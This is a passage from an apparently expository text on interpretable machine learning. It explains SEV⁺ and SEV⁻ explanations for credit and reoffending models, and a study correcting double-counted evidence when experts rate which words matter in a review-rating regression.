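| Loan amount | 3 | Refused |
| Housing and education | 3 | Refused |
| Loan amount and education | 4 | Refused |
| Loan amount and housing | 5 | Refused |
| All three | 6 | Refused |

SEV⁺ is 1, because the large loan alone is enough for a refusal. SEV⁻ is 2, because changing any one of the applicant's values still leaves at least 3 points. She would have to ask for a smaller loan and either own a home or have a degree.

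The bank could truthfully tell her that it would have refused even a typical applicant who wanted such a large loan. That explanation is short and plausible, but if she then applies for $8,000, the bank will refuse her again. SEV⁺ identifies what was sufficient for the refusal, but an applicant usually needs to know what would have to be different, which SEV⁻ identifies.

Sun and colleagues calculated SEV⁺ and SEV⁻ for a German data set of credit decisions with 20 input variables. A logistic regression with a ridge penalty had an average SEV⁺ of 1.00 and an average SEV⁻ of 1.74. With a lasso penalty, the averages were 1.00 and 1.29. On census data about income, they trained a logistic regression to give short explanations. It had an SEV⁺ of 1.00 even though none of its weights were zero, whereas a lasso version with 88% of its weights at zero had an average of 1.95.

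A short explanation is not always useful. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) studied explanations that describe what would have to change for a different outcome. Readers' satisfaction depended most on whether they trusted the explanation and found the change feasible, and less on how complex the explanation was. Sun and colleagues address feasibility with a restricted version of SEV⁻ that rules out changes to variables such as age. Some decisions then have no explanation. For example, if the applicant above can change neither her housing nor her education, no smaller loan will get her approved. When explanations of a reoffending model could not cite age or gender, 34% of its high-risk predictions had no explanation. Retraining the model reduced this to 3% but lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%.

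A plausible explanation can also hide an implausible model. Sun and colleagues criticise another method, DiCE, for producing the explanation that a man with one juvenile crime would count as low-risk if he had five. Their own method gives a more sensible explanation, that he would count as low-risk with one prior offence instead of two. But the model does lower its prediction when the juvenile crimes rise to five, so an auditor should see DiCE's explanation, even though the sensible one is more useful to the person being assessed.

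### Asking experts which variables matter

An analyst can instead ask experts which variables are relevant and build the answers into a sparse model. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) tested this in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, using a linear regression that predicts star ratings from the words in reviews of kitchen products. The model had 824 words and short phrases as input variables but only 500 training reviews. For each word, it estimated the probability that the word's weight was not zero. The participants were 48 university students and researchers, who had no special knowledge of kitchens but knew a lot about words. They used sliders to indicate how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant.

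Each slider started at zero for one group and at the model's own estimate for the other. Starting at the estimate is helpful, but it can make the model count the same data twice. Suppose the model estimates a probability of 0.80 for "sturdy", which means odds of 4 to 1, and a participant with no opinion of her own leaves the slider there. If the model treats her answer as new evidence, it multiplies its odds of 4 by her odds of 4 and gets 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, even though she added no information.

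Daee and colleagues correct for this by dividing the odds in her answer by the odds shown on the screen. If she leaves the slider at 0.80, the result is 4 / 4 = 1, so the estimate doesn't change. If she moves it to 0.90, or 9 to 1, her own contribution is 9 / 4 = 2.25. The model multiplies its odds of 4 by 2.25 to get 9 to 1, which matches her answer. Without the correction, it would have multiplied 4 by 9 to get 36 to 1, or 0.97.

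The table shows the squared error on 4,649 new reviews, for the 45 participants whose answers the researchers kept.

| Starting position of the sliders | No feedback | Feedback, uncorrected | Feedback, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | |
| The model's estimate | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Participants' knowledge improved the predictions in both groups. For example, the model estimated a probability of only 0.16 that "recommend" is relevant, while participants put it at about 0.8. The correction reduced the error further for all 22 participants who had seen the model's estimates, which suggests that double counting was a problem in practice. The total gain was modest, at about 7%.

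The correction assumes that people combine their knowledge with the number on the screen exactly as probability theory prescribes, which Daee and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. It also removes only that number's influence. A physician who has treated the patients in the training data, or read a paper based on them, would add the same evidence a second time as her own experience, and no one could tell from her answer.
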